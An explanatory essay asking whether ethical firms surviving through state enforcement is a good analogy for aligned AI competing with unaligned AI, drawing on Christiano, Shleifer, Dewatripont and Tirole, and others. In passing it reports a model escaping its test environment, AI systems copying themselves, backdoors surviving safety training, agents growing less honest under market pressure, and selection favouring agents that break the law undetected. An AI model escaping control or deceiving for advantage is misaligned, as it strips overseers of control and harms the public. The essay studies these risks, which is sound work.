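# State enforcement and the survival of ethical firms: does the comparison hold for aligned and unaligned AI?

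## Why ethical firms are compared with aligned AI

Some companies bear costs that their competitors could avoid. A tannery may clean its waste water when dumping it would be cheaper, or a carmaker may run crash tests that no buyer will ask about. They may do this because of their owners' values, a promise to customers, or the law. Such companies are called ethical firms here, and many of them stay in business while competing with rivals that would rather keep the money.

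AI safety researchers face a problem that looks similar. They worry that aligned AI, which is built to serve people, will be slower, more expensive or less capable than AI built without that care, and will lose out to it. If ethical firms can survive alongside unethical ones, perhaps aligned AI can survive alongside unaligned AI. But ethical firms have help from courts, regulators and customers, who punish rivals that cut corners, and it is much less clear who would do that to an AI system.

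### Aligned AI and what it costs

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, describes an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition concerns motives, so an aligned AI can still misread an instruction or misjudge a risk, as a loyal assistant can. An AI that pursues goals its developers and users do not want is unaligned, however competent it is.

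LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines the alignment tax as the extra money, developer time and computing power that an aligned system needs compared with an unaligned one, plus any performance it loses. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to use the unaligned version, but if alignment removes all of a system's performance, the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

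Researchers have measured parts of this tax. The simplest method is to compare a model's performance before and after training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, measures the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after that training. Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews older measurements, which are mildly encouraging. Training InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on human feedback lowered its scores on some language tests, but mixing ordinary training text back in greatly reduced the loss. In other experiments, training on human feedback made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lose some ability, but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion.

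Canale also measured how fast alignment effort grows with model size. For one kind of attack on text classifiers, the computing power needed to keep the attack's success rate under 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that researchers plant in a model and activate with a trigger, were harder to remove. Training that targeted a known trigger removed the backdoor quickly, but general safety training left it in place at four of five model sizes. Canale makes no claim about the strongest current models, but the backdoor result is a reason to be careful, since a developer who fixes only the failures that are easy to find will underestimate the tax.

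At the leading companies, the visible effects of the tax are delays and greater use of computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, relative to the work it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company monitors a model because it cannot be sure that the model is aligned, and monitoring does not make it so. A rival that did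 not care could skip the monitoring, which makes it as much of a competitive disadvantage as any other part of the tax.

Developers can accept the alignment tax or find ways to lower it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that lowering it also makes them more likely to accept it, because they more readily adopt safety techniques that are simple to add and do little to reduce a model's general abilities. The paper's technique, which adds synthetic documents to the ordinary training text, had only a marginal effect on those abilities.

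### The strategy-stealing assumption

Who ends up ahead depends on how the competition works as well as on the size of the tax. The best-known account of that competition is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which he set out in 2019. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains about as much. The people need aligned AI for this, because otherwise the unaligned AI could out-think them. Flexible influence means money, power and other resources whose holder can decide later what to use them for.

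The name comes from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, the player who moves second cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move, since an extra move never hurts, and then follow that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

In Christiano's example, people hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%. The people divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group does what the AI does. All hundred players then have equal resources and the same strategy, so the AI can expect 1% of the influence and the people together can expect 99%.

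Jessica Taylor proved the mathematical core of this argument in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Her players divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. If one coalition is *k* times as large as its opponent, it can split into *k* groups of the opponent's size, and each group can choose its moves independently by the opponent's method. By symmetry, every group expects the same share as the opponent, so the opponent can expect at most 1/(*k* + 1) of the total, or 1% when *k* = 99.

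The guarantee is weaker when the sides are closer in size. A coalition with 60% of the players can form only one full copy of an opponent with 40%, so the proof guarantees it only half. A coalition with less than half of the players has no guarantee. Taylor also points out that in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on one's position, so it is not obvious what "do what the AI does" means for someone in a different position.

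Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail. The last, "Other preferences", is the one that bears on firms. People want many things besides influence over the future, and an AI that wants nothing else can put everything it has into getting more. Christiano thinks this may give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Preferences about *how* one acquires resources are more serious. Somebody who refuses to lie, steal or poison a river cannot copy a strategy that requires it, and a competitor without such scruples may gain an advantage. If the scruples are strong, Christiano says, they probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush the unscrupulous.

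Whether ethical firms can survive depends on that exception. An ethical firm has scruples about how it makes money. A law against dumping, enforced by inspectors and fines, is a majority's agreement to crush competitors without those scruples, or at least to penalize them. When the law is enforced, the forbidden strategies stop being profitable and the symmetry returns. Without enforcement, the 99 groups don't fully copy the hundredth, because they have ruled out some of its best strategies.

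The exception also shows that scruples and the alignment tax are separate handicaps. Engineers might one day eliminate the tax, but an aligned AI would still not cheat, because the people it works for do not want it to, and it would therefore be at a disadvantage against an AI that did.

### The comparison as an argument

In a forum post titled *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, Rose (2019) compared organizations that hope to build aligned AI with a company started by somebody who worries about dangerous cars. The company could make safer cars, but the effort would be wasted if few people bought them, so Rose asked how the AI organizations planned to deal with competition. Christiano replied that buyers care somewhat about safe cars, and that legislators may be willing to regulate when the danger is mostly to others. He added that the number of AI developers is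 limited, and that the leading ones might all invest in alignment if the moral case is clear and the investment small.

Spelled out, the hopeful version of the comparison goes like this:

1. Ethical firms bear costs that their rivals could avoid.
2. Many ethical firms survive.
3. So a competitor can bear an extra cost and survive.
4. The alignment tax is an extra cost, so a modest one need not be fatal to aligned AI.

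The step from 2 to 3 assumes that somebody punishes rivals for avoiding the cost, which the list doesn't state. Suppose that cleaning its waste water costs a tannery $5 a hide, and that a rival which dumps its waste runs a 10% risk of a fine worth $60 a hide. The rival's expected penalty, the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the punishment, is $6 a hide. That is more than the $5 it saves by dumping, so the clean tannery is $1 a hide ahead. Without enforcement, the clean tannery would be $5 behind, even though its own conduct and costs were the same.

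If *c* is the cost that a firm avoids by cheating, *p* the chance of getting caught and *F* the punishment, then an ethical firm's handicap is *c* − *pF*. When *pF* is close to *c*, the handicap is close to zero, so the ethical firm's survival is weak evidence that it could survive the full *c*. It would face the full *c* against an unconstrained rival, one that skips the cost and goes unpunished. An aligned AI would face the same full handicap if its unaligned competitor had no penalty to fear.

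Christiano's optimism about modest taxes rests on a version of the missing premise. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, he guesses that society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap in efficiency between safe and unsafe AI, but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold gap, because unsafe investments would quickly outgrow everything else. Handling the gap means acting to offset it. He expects researchers to prefer working on projects they think benefit people, which would put unsafe projects at a disadvantage, and he notes that when the gap is small, regulation need only favor safe projects very slightly. So he is claiming that a small tax still requires some enforcement, though only a little.

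### Courts, regulators and customers

An enforcer is anyone who can detect a breach and penalize the offender. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists three sources of pressure on companies to make their products safe: market forces, liability law and regulation. In practice, the enforcers are customers, courts and regulators. A court usually acts after the harm, when a victim sues and wins. A regulator can act earlier, by setting a standard or inspecting a factory. Customers punish a company by buying elsewhere or paying less, which requires them to know what they are buying.

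Customers often do not punish companies for unsafe products. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge, and add that even experts find it hard to explain the decisions of neural networks. Customers also have little reason to punish harm that falls on somebody else. When Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles in 2018 for a possible brake fault, the people at risk included pedestrians, who could not respond by refusing to buy. An ethical firm may want to build in safeguards against misuse but find that they do not pay if neither liability nor regulation makes careless companies bear the harm they cause. Microsoft therefore called for enforceable rules on facial recognition that would require such safeguards of companies generally.

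Askell and colleagues judge that all these incentives appear weaker for AI than for most industries. Which incentive keeps ethical firms in business matters greatly for the comparison, because courts and regulators are part of the state and customers are not. If customers alone can keep ethical firms in business, the survival of those firms is evidence about what can happen where no government reaches.

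### Companies in competition and AI systems in competition

Discussions of this subject often conflate two contests. In one, AI companies compete for customers, talent and the advantages of being first, and the alignment tax is a business expense. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which companies might all prefer to be careful, but each has a reason to hurry if the others do. They concede that the pressure to cut corners weakens when being first is not an advantage, since latecomers can learn from a pioneer's research. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a more pessimistic model, in which companies sometimes keep racing even when the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Christiano, in his reply to Rose, is somewhat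 more hopeful about companies that are ahead, which he says can bear a tax roughly as large as their lead.

In the other contest, the one in the 99-to-1 example, people with aligned AI compete against unaligned AI for influence over the future. Courts can reach an AI company through its owners, bank account and address, but an unaligned AI that has escaped its developer's control may have none of these, so a regulator that can fine the developer may have no power over the AI. Ethical firms are therefore direct evidence about the contest between companies, because AI companies are firms, but only an analogy for the contest between AI systems. The two contests affect each other, because companies that skip the alignment tax to ship first are a likely source of unaligned AI. If enough companies do this, people will start with far less than 99%.

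People disagree about whether differences in enforcement undermine the comparison. One view is that ethical standards survive in business because enforcers police the firms that would drop them, so aligned AI could not count on surviving against an AI that nobody polices. Another is that standards can survive without the state, because customers, trading partners and trade bodies also punish cheats, and a good reputation is worth money. A third is that an unaligned AI would still be constrained by the law or by a majority strong enough to stop it.

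## The view that standards survive because rivals are policed

On this view, an ethical firm whose rivals went unpunished would have to drop its standards or close, even if its owners cared about them as much as ever. The reasoning comes from the economist Andrei Shleifer, who argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) that practices people blame on greed often spread through competition, among owners who would rather avoid them.

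### How competition spreads a practice that owners dislike

Shleifer's typical owner cares about behaving ethically, but only as one good among many, and he buys more of it when he is rich and less when he is poor. Suppose a competitor cuts its costs by adopting a practice that most people condemn. The competitor lowers its prices, the market price falls, and every firm earns less, including those that have not adopted the practice. The owner now has less income, so he spends less on ethics. If competition had already reduced his profits to zero, he must adopt the practice too or close.

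One of Shleifer's five examples is corruption in which an official takes a bribe and lets the briber pay the government less than he owes. Suppose an importer owes a $20 tariff on each crate and pays a customs officer $5 to let it through without the tariff. He saves $15 a crate and can undercut importers who pay in full, so they must bribe too or go out of business. Neither the importer nor the officer has a reason to report the bribe, since both gain from it. But when an official demands a bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to, the bribe raises the firm's costs, so the firm has good reason to complain to the police.

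The officials who enforce the rules compete as well. In some countries, senior officials auction off the posts that bring in the most bribes. Honest candidates can't afford these posts because they would never earn the price back, so enforcement jobs such as customs officer go to people willing to take bribes.

### What the penalty has to achieve

A simple market shows how large a penalty rivals must face for an ethical firm to compete. A good costs $10 to make to an ethical standard and $9 without it. Competition is intense, so the price falls to the cost of the cheapest producer. If nobody punishes firms that drop the standard, the price is $9 and the ethical firm loses $1 on every unit it sells. If a firm that drops the standard faces a 5% chance of a $20 fine per unit, its expected penalty is $1 per unit. This raises its expected cost to $10, the same as the ethical firm's.

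The economist Gary Becker made this way of thinking about punishment standard in 1968. It implies that an enforcer who rarely catches offenders can compensate with a larger fine. In the table, the fine stays at $20 and the chance of being caught changes.

| Chance of the fine | Rival's cost with expected fine | Market price | Ethical firm's profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9.00 | $9.00 | −$1.00 |
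| 2.5% | $9.50 | $9.50 | −$0.50 |
| 5% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $0 |
| 10% | $11.00 | $10.00 | $0 |

When the chance of detection is 10%, dropping the standard is no longer profitable, and the ethical firms set the price. At 2.5%, the ethical firm still loses money, only more slowly. Under the break-even constraint, a firm that keeps losing money must close, however much its owners value its standards, so weak enforcement may only delay the closure. A practice that is very hard to detect needs a huge fine. At a 1% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $100 a unit, ten times what the good costs to make.

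Some firms can survive the loss because they earn more than they need to stay in business, an excess economists call a rent. Suppose a famous brand lets one firm charge $2 above the market price. When everyone keeps the standard, the firm sells at $12 and earns $2 a unit, and it could earn $3 by dropping the standard. After its rivals drop theirs, the market price falls by $1, so the firm sells at $11 and earns $1, or $2 if it joins them. The standard still costs it $1 a unit, but that is now half of what it could earn instead of a third. This is Shleifer's income effect, and it explains why he expects moral pressure to work on companies like Nike, which earns rents from its name, and on universities with large endowments. The policing view therefore has to allow some exceptions, because an ethical firm with a strong brand can survive for a long time among unpunished rivals, though its owners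 give up a larger share of their potential profit as the price falls.

Shleifer is not confident that governments will do the policing well. Where a state has limited power to enforce its rules, he expects that it will not stop practices that cut costs, which is partly why corruption remains so common. But he thinks competition is likely to promote ethical behavior in the long run, because the competition that spreads bad practices also makes societies richer. He argues that richer people will pay more for ethical behavior, both as customers and as voters who fund enforcement, and that their ideas of what is ethical tend to improve. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole later reached a result even more favorable to competition.

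The long run is not much help to a firm that is losing $1 a unit now. Shleifer's hope also depends partly on better enforcement, so it supports the policing view as much as it qualifies it. And it assumes that competitors want to be ethical and will buy more ethics when they can afford it, which is a fair assumption about most business owners. But an unaligned AI would not want to be more ethical as it got richer.

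### Why a small handicap can compound

A firm that pays its profits out to its owners starts each year from roughly the same place, so a small handicap stays small. In Christiano's 99-to-1 example, the people and the unaligned AI can both reinvest their gains, so a handicap compounds.

Suppose both sides reinvest everything, and the unaligned AI's resources grow faster by *g* per period because it skips some cost that the people bear. The people start with a lead of 99 to 1. After *t* periods their lead is 99 × e^(−*gt*), which falls to 1 when

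*t* = ln(99) / *g*.

The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the two sides reach parity after about 460 periods if the gap is one percentage point per period, and after about 92 if it is five points. With the smaller gap, parity takes about 460 years if a period is a year, but under nine years if it is a week.

The people would look safe for much of that time. With a gap of one percentage point, they would hold about 91% of everything after 230 periods, half after 460, and 1% after 920.

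A modest alignment tax could produce such a gap. If both sides would otherwise grow by 20% per period, and alignment uses up a twentieth of what the people could reinvest, the people grow by only 19%. A one-time loss does much less damage. Losing a tenth of their resources at the start would cut the people's lead from 99 to 1 to about 89 to 1, and the lead would then stay there.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the gap never changes, that nobody polices the faster side and that growth has no limit. If research keeps reducing how much alignment slows growth, so that a one-point gap halves every 100 periods, the people's lead never falls below about 23 to 1. If a five-point gap shrinks at the same rate, the AI still catches up, but after about 146 periods instead of 92. If both sides run out of land or energy before they reach parity, growth stops and the people may keep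 their lead.

Policing changes the result as it does for firms. Suppose that in every period the unaligned AI has a 5% chance of losing a fifth of its resources to an enforcer. This lowers its growth by about one percentage point, enough to cancel a one-point growth advantage. The enforcement doesn't need to be severe, but it has to last as long as the advantage does, and it has to take resources away, because a reprimand alone would not slow the AI's growth.

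### Selection among AI agents

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks used the theory of natural selection to argue that a dishonest strategy can spread without anybody choosing it. Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that copies resemble the originals, and that some members get copied more than others. AI agents meet these conditions because companies keep the agents that perform well, modify them, and discard the rest.

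Two agents could have identical instructions except that one must never break the law and the other must never get caught breaking it. They would behave alike most of the time, but the second would occasionally gain an advantage by breaking the law undetected. Over many rounds of copying, agents like the second would come to dominate. Hendrycks concludes that competition will tend to favor selfish AIs, meaning ones that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend harm.

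This is Shleifer's mechanism with copying in place of price cuts, and it depends just as much on weak enforcement. If agents that broke the law usually lost more than they gained, companies would copy law-abiding agents instead. Hendrycks includes regulation and coalitions of AIs against cheats among the possible remedies.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested how selection affects AI agents. They gave 20 copies of the same model slightly different instructions and asked them to solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a modified copy of a successful agent's instructions. The researchers never told the agents the payment rules or that they could go bankrupt.

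In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer and had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. Their average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. Accuracy fell to 10%, and by the end some agents had instructions to be silent calculators and show no reasoning. Careful working takes tokens, so selection for low costs removed it, although nobody had set out to make the agents inaccurate.

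If accuracy stands in for an ethical standard, the fine represents perfect enforcement, because it applied to every error. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the fine, since the two markets also differed in whether tokens cost anything. A third version had neither fines nor token costs and replaced agents at random. Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%, a change too uncertain to count as a trend. Accuracy therefore did not visibly suffer without fines when tokens were free. A market with both fines and token costs, which Pilgrim and colleagues suggest as a follow-up, would represent an ethical firm's situation and could show how large the fine must be to protect a standard that costs something.

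Competition can also make models less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the messages that simulated audiences liked best. In the sales task, customers preferred one trained model's pitches to the original's about 56% of the time, and the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Disinformation in the other model's social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. These rates are low, and in one of the ten comparisons the harmful behavior became rarer, but the increases occurred even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The customers judged only the pitches, so a false claim that sounded good carried no penalty. A real company could face one, but El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the harm unless a court finds the company liable. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026)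 reviews similar studies and reports that the behavior of AI agents in markets repeatedly gets worse when honesty is no longer rewarded.

The results are more encouraging where misconduct is penalized. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten AI agents competed for points by picking posts for online forums, and harmful posts could be removed. The three agents with the fewest harmful picks took the top three places. The two agents with the most harmful picks had at least a quarter of their posts removed and finished at the bottom. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful picks.

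Yet the punishment did not make the offenders behave better, and they kept picking harmful posts and losing points. Becker's offender weighs the expected penalty and decides against the crime, whereas these agents ignored the penalty and fell behind. Either outcome lets an ethical competitor survive, so an enforcer does not need to deter an unaligned AI if it can keep taking away what the AI gains by cheating.

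Researchers disagree about how soon selection could escape human control. In *Reply to Boudry*, published in the scientific journal *PNAS*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their warning that AI could start to evolve on its own. Maarten Boudry had agreed that this would be a serious threat but thought they overstated how close it was. The dispute centers on the difference between breeding, in which people decide which AI systems to copy, and an ecosystem, in which the systems copy themselves without anyone choosing which ones.

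Breeders are enforcers, since they can discard any system that misbehaves. Müller and colleagues reply that breeders can judge only by outward behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. This shows that systems can leave a breeder's control, but not that selection has begun to act on them outside it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction but think regulators can't use it yet, because nobody has defined a measurable point at which they should step in. They propose checking whether a system can copy itself and pass on changes, and whether pressures such as market performance decide which versions survive.

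### Institutions that stop needing people

The same pressure can do harm even when no AI misbehaves. In the scenario Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*, each AI system does what its owner asks. Companies and governments replace people with these systems because they are cheaper and better, until people can no longer influence the institutions they depend on. Here, human involvement is the standard that puts a company at a disadvantage. A company that insists on checking its AI's decisions will be slower than one that lets the AI decide, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fall behind, perhaps until it can't compete at all.

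Existing rules widen the cost gap between employing people and using AI. An employer has to pay minimum wages, meet safety standards and contribute to social security, and its workers owe income tax. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI systems operate in a "regulatory vacuum" with few equivalent costs. In the market with the $20 fine, the state protected the ethical firm by fining its rivals, but here it adds to the costs of the firm that keeps its human workers.

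A government could reverse this by taxing revenue from AI or by requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such measures but regard them mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. A country that enforces the rule also bears a cost that other countries avoid, so it is like an ethical firm with no state to police its rivals. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues think success depends on international coordination.

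Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that governments would keep wanting to enforce such rules. States have historically needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given citizens some leverage. They compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less need to attend to its people. AI companies would also have more money for lobbying. Shleifer's long-run hope is also in doubt, because it depends on growth making people richer. If AI does most of the work, households will lose their main source of income unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, and they will have less to spend on ethical goods or on enforcement.

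This argument concerns the direction of incentives and reveals little about their strength. If human oversight cost a company 1% of its revenue, a small tax on rivals without it could offset their advantage. The worry is greatest if oversight makes a company many times slower, since a government would then have to give up most of the benefit of AI to protect that company.

### Handicaps that remain when alignment is free

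In a July 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on the risks of advanced AI, asked whether good values could compete if engineers eliminated the technical disadvantages of alignment. He separates the usual alignment tax, which better research can reduce, from disadvantages that come from the values themselves and would remain.

The scruples that worried Christiano are one such handicap, and Carlsmith adds several more. Biological humans are fragile, so people who care about them have to protect them, and an opponent can gain leverage by threatening them. Cautious people stop to consider whether a plan would cause suffering, while a less reflective competitor goes ahead. An AI that doesn't care what its successors value can also skip the work of making sure they share its goals.

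An enforcer can offset some of these handicaps more easily than others. Refusing to steal is no disadvantage if thieves reliably lose what they take. Caution is harder to protect, because a faster competitor has done nothing wrong, and the only remedy is to make everybody wait. Protecting humans may require somebody to stop attacks before they happen, since a fine afterward would not bring the victims back.

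Carlsmith also distinguishes these handicaps from an ordinary arms race, where both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons and so have a reason to agree on limits and accept an enforcer. His hardest case is a value system he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to travel to the next one 1% faster. Anybody who wanted the galaxy for something, even for making paperclips, would find that absurdly wasteful. But a locust has no reason to agree to stop, because burning resources is what it wants. An enforcer would have to prevent it from arising or keep it too weak to matter. Carlsmith leans toward constraining competition in this way, though he finds the amount of control it would take frightening.

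Whether a locust would win if nobody stopped it depends on how hard it is to seize territory that others already hold. Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics. A reader who commented on the transcript put the chance that defenders would have the advantage at about 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. If defenders have the advantage, slower settlers can keep whatever they reach first without an enforcer's help, and the locusts gain only unclaimed galaxies by being faster.

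## The view that standards can survive without the state

A firm may keep a costly standard even when no inspector is watching. Its owner may care about the standard enough to pay for it, or fear losing customers who learn that the firm cheated. AI companies may have a further reason if alignment costs little or makes their products easier to sell.

### Why fiercer competition need not lower a standard

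Shleifer expected competition to make owners less ethical, at least in the short run. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) ask whether more competition makes owners more likely to act on the excuse that if they refuse to do something wrong, another firm will do it instead. They find that under certain conditions it does not, and an owner chooses the same standard against two rivals as against two hundred. They call this the irrelevance result. It holds even when customers prefer the lower standard, as some patients do when they look for a doctor who prescribes opioids freely.

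To derive it, let *a* be the firm's standard, *c*(*a*) the cost of making one unit to that standard, and *W*(*a*) the moral worth of the standard per unit. The owner gives that worth a weight of *k*, so *kW*(*a*) is what the standard is worth to him in dollars. Buyers may dislike the standard, and *f*(*a*) is their dislike in dollars, which is negative if they like it. If the firm charges a price *p*, buyers respond to the net price

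*q* = *p* + *f*(*a*).

The firm sells *D*(*q*) units, and the owner's payoff is

[*q* − *f*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) + *kW*(*a*)] × *D*(*q*).

Suppose the owner has settled on a net price. If he raises the standard, he can adjust the ordinary price to keep *q* where it was, so he sells the same number of units as before. The best standard is therefore the one that makes *kW*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) − *f*(*a*) as large as possible, which happens where

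*kW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *f*′(*a*).

Demand does not appear in this condition, so it does not depend on how readily buyers switch to a rival. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, owners also care about the harm that rivals do. This adds a term to the payoff, but that term does not depend on *a* once the owner has chosen *q*.

For example, suppose a standard raises the cost of a unit from $10 to $12 and lowers what buyers will pay by $1, and the owner values meeting the standard at $4 a unit. He must cut his price by $1 to keep his customers, so the standard costs him $3 a unit. By his own valuation, he is $1 better off on every unit, however many he sells.

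When competition is fierce, a firm that annoys its customers loses more of them. But it earns less from each one, because competition has pushed down its markup, so each lost customer matters less. Suppose a firm earns $10 per customer and would lose 10% of its customers if it annoyed them as much as losing a dollar would. The annoyance costs the firm an average of $1 per customer. If competition makes customers twice as ready to leave, the firm would lose 20% of them, but its markup falls to $5, so the average loss is still $1. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the reduced-stakes effect.

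They reach a different conclusion from Shleifer because they assume that an owner's conscience does not depend on his income. Shleifer's owner spends less on ethical conduct when he is poorer, whereas in the irrelevance result *k* stays the same however little the firm earns. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, calls it debatable whether richer people are more ethical. If they are not, Shleifer's income effect disappears.

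The result depends on three assumptions. Owners must care about consequences in proportion to their sales, so two tons of pollution trouble them twice as much as one. Prices must be free to move. The cost of a higher standard must be proportional to output, as when every unit needs a more expensive part.

That last assumption is doubtful for AI. A developer pays for much of its alignment research once per model, however many people use the model. A safety test that costs $1 million adds $1 per customer for a company with a million customers, but $10 for a company with 100,000. If competition divides the market among a larger number of smaller companies, each has more reason to skip the test, even if its owners' values have not changed.

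The derivation also assumes that buyers can see what each firm does. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, suppose instead that buyers know only the average standard in an industry. They point out that Volkswagen's emissions scandal damaged the reputation of other carmakers too. If there are *n* firms, a change in one firm's standard moves the average by only 1/*n* as much, so *f*′ in the condition above shrinks to *f*′/*n*. Suppose buyers would pay $5 more for a better standard. A monopolist that adopts it can charge the full $5 more, but one firm among five can charge only $1 more, because the average rises by only a fifth as much. When buyers care about ethics, more competitors therefore mean lower standards, although the part of the standard that rests on the owner's own values does not change.

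Some experimental evidence supports the irrelevance result. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in which sellers could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or pay more to reduce the harm. Many buyers and sellers avoided the harmful product, and buyers paid extra for the responsible one. More competition did not reduce their concern for third parties. But these buyers liked the higher standard, so the experiment does not test the harder case in which buyers dislike it.

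### Willing owners can still go bankrupt

A firm that has to cover its costs may be unable to keep the standard that costs $2 a unit and makes the good worth $1 less to buyers. If a rival skips the standard, makes the good for $10 and sells it for $10, the ethical firm can charge only $9. It spends $12 on each unit, so it loses $3. Its owner values the standard at $4 a unit and would gladly carry on, but the firm goes bankrupt.

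So the irrelevance result shows that an owner can remain willing to be ethical, but not that the firm will survive. Dewatripont and Tirole acknowledge the problem and add a break-even constraint to their model. Under this constraint, an ethical firm that is losing money lowers its standard until it can cover its costs, rather than closing. In the example, where the firm must keep the whole standard or none of it, the owner has to drop it or shut down.

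When buyers dislike the standard and switch sellers very readily, every firm's standard falls toward that of the least ethical owner. Dewatripont and Tirole call this a race to the ethical bottom. They find that one profit-seeking firm is enough to start it in a market of nonprofits, which would otherwise keep the standard that is best for society. This fits a study they cite of American hospitals, in which nonprofits that faced more competition from for-profit hospitals tied their managers' pay and job security more closely to financial results, and donors then gave them less.

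Without state enforcement, competition can still leave ethical standards well above zero, because owners are not the only people with values. Some workers accept lower wages to work for a firm they approve of, and some investors accept lower returns. This makes a higher standard cheaper even for an owner who doesn't care about it, so competition does not remove it. An unaligned AI competing on its own account might have no workers or investors of this kind. It would then be the least ethical competitor, and only its customers' preferences would hold its standard up.

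Buyers who like a standard support it only as far as they will pay for it. Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, give an example with two firms, one selfish and one ethical. The selfish firm sets a standard of 1, because that is what buyers will pay for, while the ethical firm's owner would like to set 1.75. He can do so while buyers are slow to switch between firms. As they switch more readily, the firm would lose money at 1.75, so he cuts the standard to 1.57, then to 1.34 and eventually to 1.11. He cares as much as before, but his values now add only 0.11 to the standard instead of 0.75.

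Ponthière and Stevens contrast this with the view of the economist William Baumol, who also thought that competition rules out voluntary ethics on a large scale but did not find that depressing. He did not want company managers deciding moral questions for everyone else. In his view, the state should set the rules, and a responsible firm is one that does not try to undermine them.

An ethical firm that can stay solvent may be a tough competitor. If its rivals are worse, taking customers from them does some good, so its owner has more reason than a selfish owner to cut prices. Dewatripont and Tirole find that ethical firms can have larger market shares than unethical ones when most of the market is unethical. The ethical firm needs enough profit to pay for the price cuts, or investors who will cover the losses. An AI company with committed backers could compete this way as long as their money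 lasted.

### When prices cannot move

Dewatripont and Tirole's other exception concerns fixed prices. Regulators set taxi fares, notaries' fees and, in some countries, doctors' fees. A doctor who can't lower her fee has to attract patients in other ways, such as writing unnecessary prescriptions for patients who want them. The reduced-stakes effect doesn't arise, because competition can't shrink her markup. In the earlier example, customers became twice as ready to leave, but the markup fell from $10 to $5, so each dollar's worth of annoyance still cost the firm $1. If a regulator holds the markup at $10, that cost doubles to $2, and the owner has more reason to give in to customers.

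When prices are fixed, more competition therefore raises standards that buyers like and lowers standards that they dislike. Free chatbots are in a similar position to the doctor, since a company cannot win users by lowering a price that is already zero. It has to compete on what the chatbot does, which is good for standards that users like and bad for those they find annoying.

With fixed prices, the same market can also settle at either a high or a low standard. Suppose two doctors earn a fixed $6 per patient, and patients choose the more lenient doctor or split equally if both have the same standard. If both are strict, a doctor who became lenient would win the other half of the patients, gaining $3 per patient in the market. If she values strictness at $4 for each of those patients, she stays strict. If the other doctor is already lenient, she would earn nothing and protect nobody by staying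 strict, because he would have all the patients, so she becomes lenient too.

Dewatripont and Tirole see a similar force in an experiment in which people could give up €10 to save a mouse's life. Many more people kept the money when the mouse would survive only if seven others gave up their €10 as well.

### Which kinds of misconduct competition encourages

Thanassoulis's model explains how misconduct can arise in both crowded and concentrated markets. He gives a British example of each. Payment protection insurance was mis-sold in a market of more than 6,000 firms, and the LIBOR scandal involved an interest rate set by at most 18 banks.

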